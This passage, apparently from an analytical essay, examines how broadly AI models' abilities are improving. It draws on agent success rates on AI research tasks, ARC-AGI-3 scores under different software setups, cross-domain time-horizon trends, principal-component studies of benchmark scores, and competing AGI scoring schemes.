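Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon for 80 percent success was roughly one-fifth as long, so a model can handle a much narrower range of tasks when users need reliability.

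If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are taken as the middle of OpenAI's two bands, a curve of this form through the October figures gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. By this estimate the horizon doubled every five months, but the estimate is crude because each curve is drawn through only two points. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. If they learned to delegate the tasks that suit agents, the success rate would rise without any change in the models.

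The spread between kinds of task is more relevant to widening. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Both kinds belong to the same occupation, and the people who do them work at the same company, use the same software and share much of their vocabulary. A builder's claim that a system had "added AI research" would be fairly accurate for monitoring training runs but not for writing this code.

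The gap has several possible explanations. A training run produces a steady record of measurements, and many faults show up as a sudden change in one of them. Code that serves models has to fit the company's own machines and software, much of which outsiders have never written about, and it can give correct answers but still be too slow. The serving tasks may also have been longer. Only the need to fit the company's own systems involves local knowledge of the kind Patel stresses, and the success rates alone can't separate its effect from the others.

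Whatever the cause, the weaker task limits how much time agents save. Suppose the two kinds of task take up equal shares of a researcher's time, agents work instantly, and a person must redo every failure from the start. The share of the work left for people is

$$\frac{(1 - 0.79) + (1 - 0.25)}{2} = 0.48$$

so the researcher gets through about 2.1 times as much. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 2.7 times. Raising success at serving code to 79 percent would raise it to 4.8 times. As a system gets wider, more of the remaining value lies in the tasks it still does badly, and those may be the ones for which training data are hardest to get.

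Success without help is also a stricter standard than usefulness. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a different measure, Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they would take people, and Claude made some of the ratings.

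Choosing what to research is the hardest part to measure. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement. The company sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited all of those to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. Agents therefore appear to be improving at this too, although a few interviews aren't enough to tell how fast.

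### Unfamiliar games

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows a simple grid and offers a few actions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal, and plan a series of moves. The designers use only what they call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be counted, so a player gains little from having read the web.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, set the difficulty by trying the games on people. As a group, human testers can solve every game, though not necessarily each tester individually. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, which penalises a system that wins by trying everything.

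Scores depend heavily on the software around the model:

| System | Setup | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Model baseline | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Inside NVIDIA's agent system, AVO | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps only its own notes | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps its reasoning between moves | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Keeps its reasoning between moves | 100 |

The figures for Opus 5 come from NVIDIA (2026), and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no frontier model on the public leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed the history as it grew long.

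These settings contain nothing about the games, so they are very different from a hand-written game-playing program. They mainly spare a model from rediscovering what it worked out a few moves earlier. Memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score more than extra thinking did. With notes alone, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 98.4 percent at medium effort, and the run cost $19,285 instead of $48,090.

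But a high score doesn't require a broad system. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using software that anyone can download and run offline. Competition entries play a separate hidden set of games, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Teams build their entries for these games, and the programs wouldn't be expected to do unrelated tasks such as preparing a tax return.

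GPT-6 Astra's scores of 99.9 percent here and 20.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index support the same conclusion. In a game, the player sees the result of every move, everything relevant is on one small grid, and play ends when the player has won. A freelance project may involve large files and specialised software, and the agent does not find out whether the client likes the result until it has finished. Learning quickly in a closed setting has not been enough to make a model good at freelance work. A system can therefore be close to the human standard on a test inspired by one of the two definitions of intelligence that opened the discussion of widening, yet well below that standard in range of achievement.

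### Whether abilities rise together

If training in some domains improves most others, a model that gains in one should usually gain in the rest. METR compared progress across fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In programming, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. In operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

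So the fields were at very different levels, though several were improving at about the same speed. Even if the ratio between two fields' horizons stays constant, the gap can stop mattering in practice. If a field lags by a factor of 64 and its horizon doubles every five months, it reaches the leader's present level after six doublings, or 30 months. By then the leader may be able to do tasks 64 times as long, but many jobs don't require tasks of that length.

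Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a common factor directly in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of test scores that varies most between models, then the next such combination, and so on. In its simplest form, with one factor, the idea is

$$s_{ij} = a_j + b_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, $g_i$ is the model's general capability, $b_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. One component dominated, and models that were high on it did well on nearly everything. The next separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group, hence the title. In an earlier analysis of language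 models, *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had found that a single component accounted for about 80 percent of the variation between models.

A common factor need not come from transfer, as Burnham also pointed out. Laboratories try to improve on all the tests at once. Suppose that performance in law, accounting and chemistry each depends only on training tasks from the same field, and rises 10 points each time their number doubles:

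| Model | Training tasks in each field | Score in each field |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 40 |
| Second | 2,000 | 50 |
| Third | 4,000 | 60 |

The scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor, the size of the laboratory's training budget, explains all the variation between the models. Yet practice in law has not improved performance in chemistry. Larger networks and better pretraining text could produce the same pattern, because they also improve many fields at once.

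To tell the explanations apart, a laboratory would have to increase training in some fields but not others. It could train the third model on 4,000 tasks each in law and accounting but leave chemistry at 1,000. In this example, the chemistry score would stay at 40 without transfer, so any gain would have come from the other fields. The small experiments with open models did something like this, with mixed results. Frontier laboratories have not published an equivalent test. Outsiders can't get the same evidence by comparing released models, because they don't know how many tasks each laboratory used in each field.

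Anthropic's comparison of recent models fits a strong common factor with other influences on top of it. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows | 31.4 | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Scientific research | 52.6 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| Operating a computer | 83.5 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 |
| Simulated robots | 27.6 | 64.9 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
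| Office work (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 52.0 |
| Freelance projects | 17.9 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Reading charts | 44.8 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 71.0 |
| Hard academic questions | 65.6 | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 |

Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 in every row of the table, by margins ranging from 4.6 points in office work to 37.3 points with simulated robots. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are nearly level on freelance projects, but Opus leads by more than 10 points on academic questions and Astra by more than 9 on scientific research. If every score depended on general capability and nothing else, one of the two would lead on every test. Weaknesses can also disappear quickly. Fable 5.1 was far behind Astra at reading charts, but Fable 5.2 is slightly ahead.

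All of these tasks have a stated goal and a way to score the result. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found that progress on clearly defined tasks had sped up to 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI. Such gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. A common factor among benchmarks could therefore partly measure ability at work that is easy to benchmark.

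### Scoring an uneven profile

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), one of several proposed scales of progress toward AGI, rates systems by comparing their performance with that of skilled adults. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately, and a general system must reach a level on most tasks, though not all, to be given that rating. The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI. The rating of a system with more uneven abilities depends on how many tasks count as "most".

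*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality on five levels, from an agent confined to one narrow kind of task to one that can handle the full range of human cognitive work. It grades autonomy, the complexity of an agent's goals and its power to affect its surroundings separately, so a system doesn't count as more general merely because it works for longer without supervision. But grading generality still requires a standard for what counts as handling a task. Fable 5.2, for example, can attempt projects in every category of the Remote Labor Index, but it fails at most of them.

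Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
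| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total is an average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. By this measure, GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI and scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which came out about two and a half years earlier. If the total were instead the lowest of the ten ability scores, both models would get zero, which would show no progress. GPT-4 had no abilities at the full adult level, and GPT-5 had two.

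The average is informative for a firm that can give a model the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people. The minimum is better for a job that needs every ability, such as that of Ngo's chief executive, who needs long-term memory however well they write. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia. A definition of AGI that requires human-level performance on nearly all cognitive tasks is much closer to the minimum than to the average.

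Both the average and the minimum depend on how abilities are divided up. Suppose storing and retrieving long-term memories counted as a single ability, scored at the average of the two. GPT-5 would then have nine scores that add up to 55 out of 90, so its average would rise from 57 to 61 percent and its minimum from zero to 20 percent, with no change to the model. Anyone can also drive the minimum to zero by naming a narrow enough ability that the system lacks, so the minimum is a poor guide for a builder deciding what to add next.

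*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how uneven a model's abilities are and giving each model a profile of strengths and weaknesses. A profile is more useful than a total score to someone widening a system because it shows which abilities improved after a new round of training and which lagged or got worse. It would also help users decide which tasks to delegate. A researcher at OpenAI would learn more from the separate figures of 79 and 25 percent than from any single figure for AI research.
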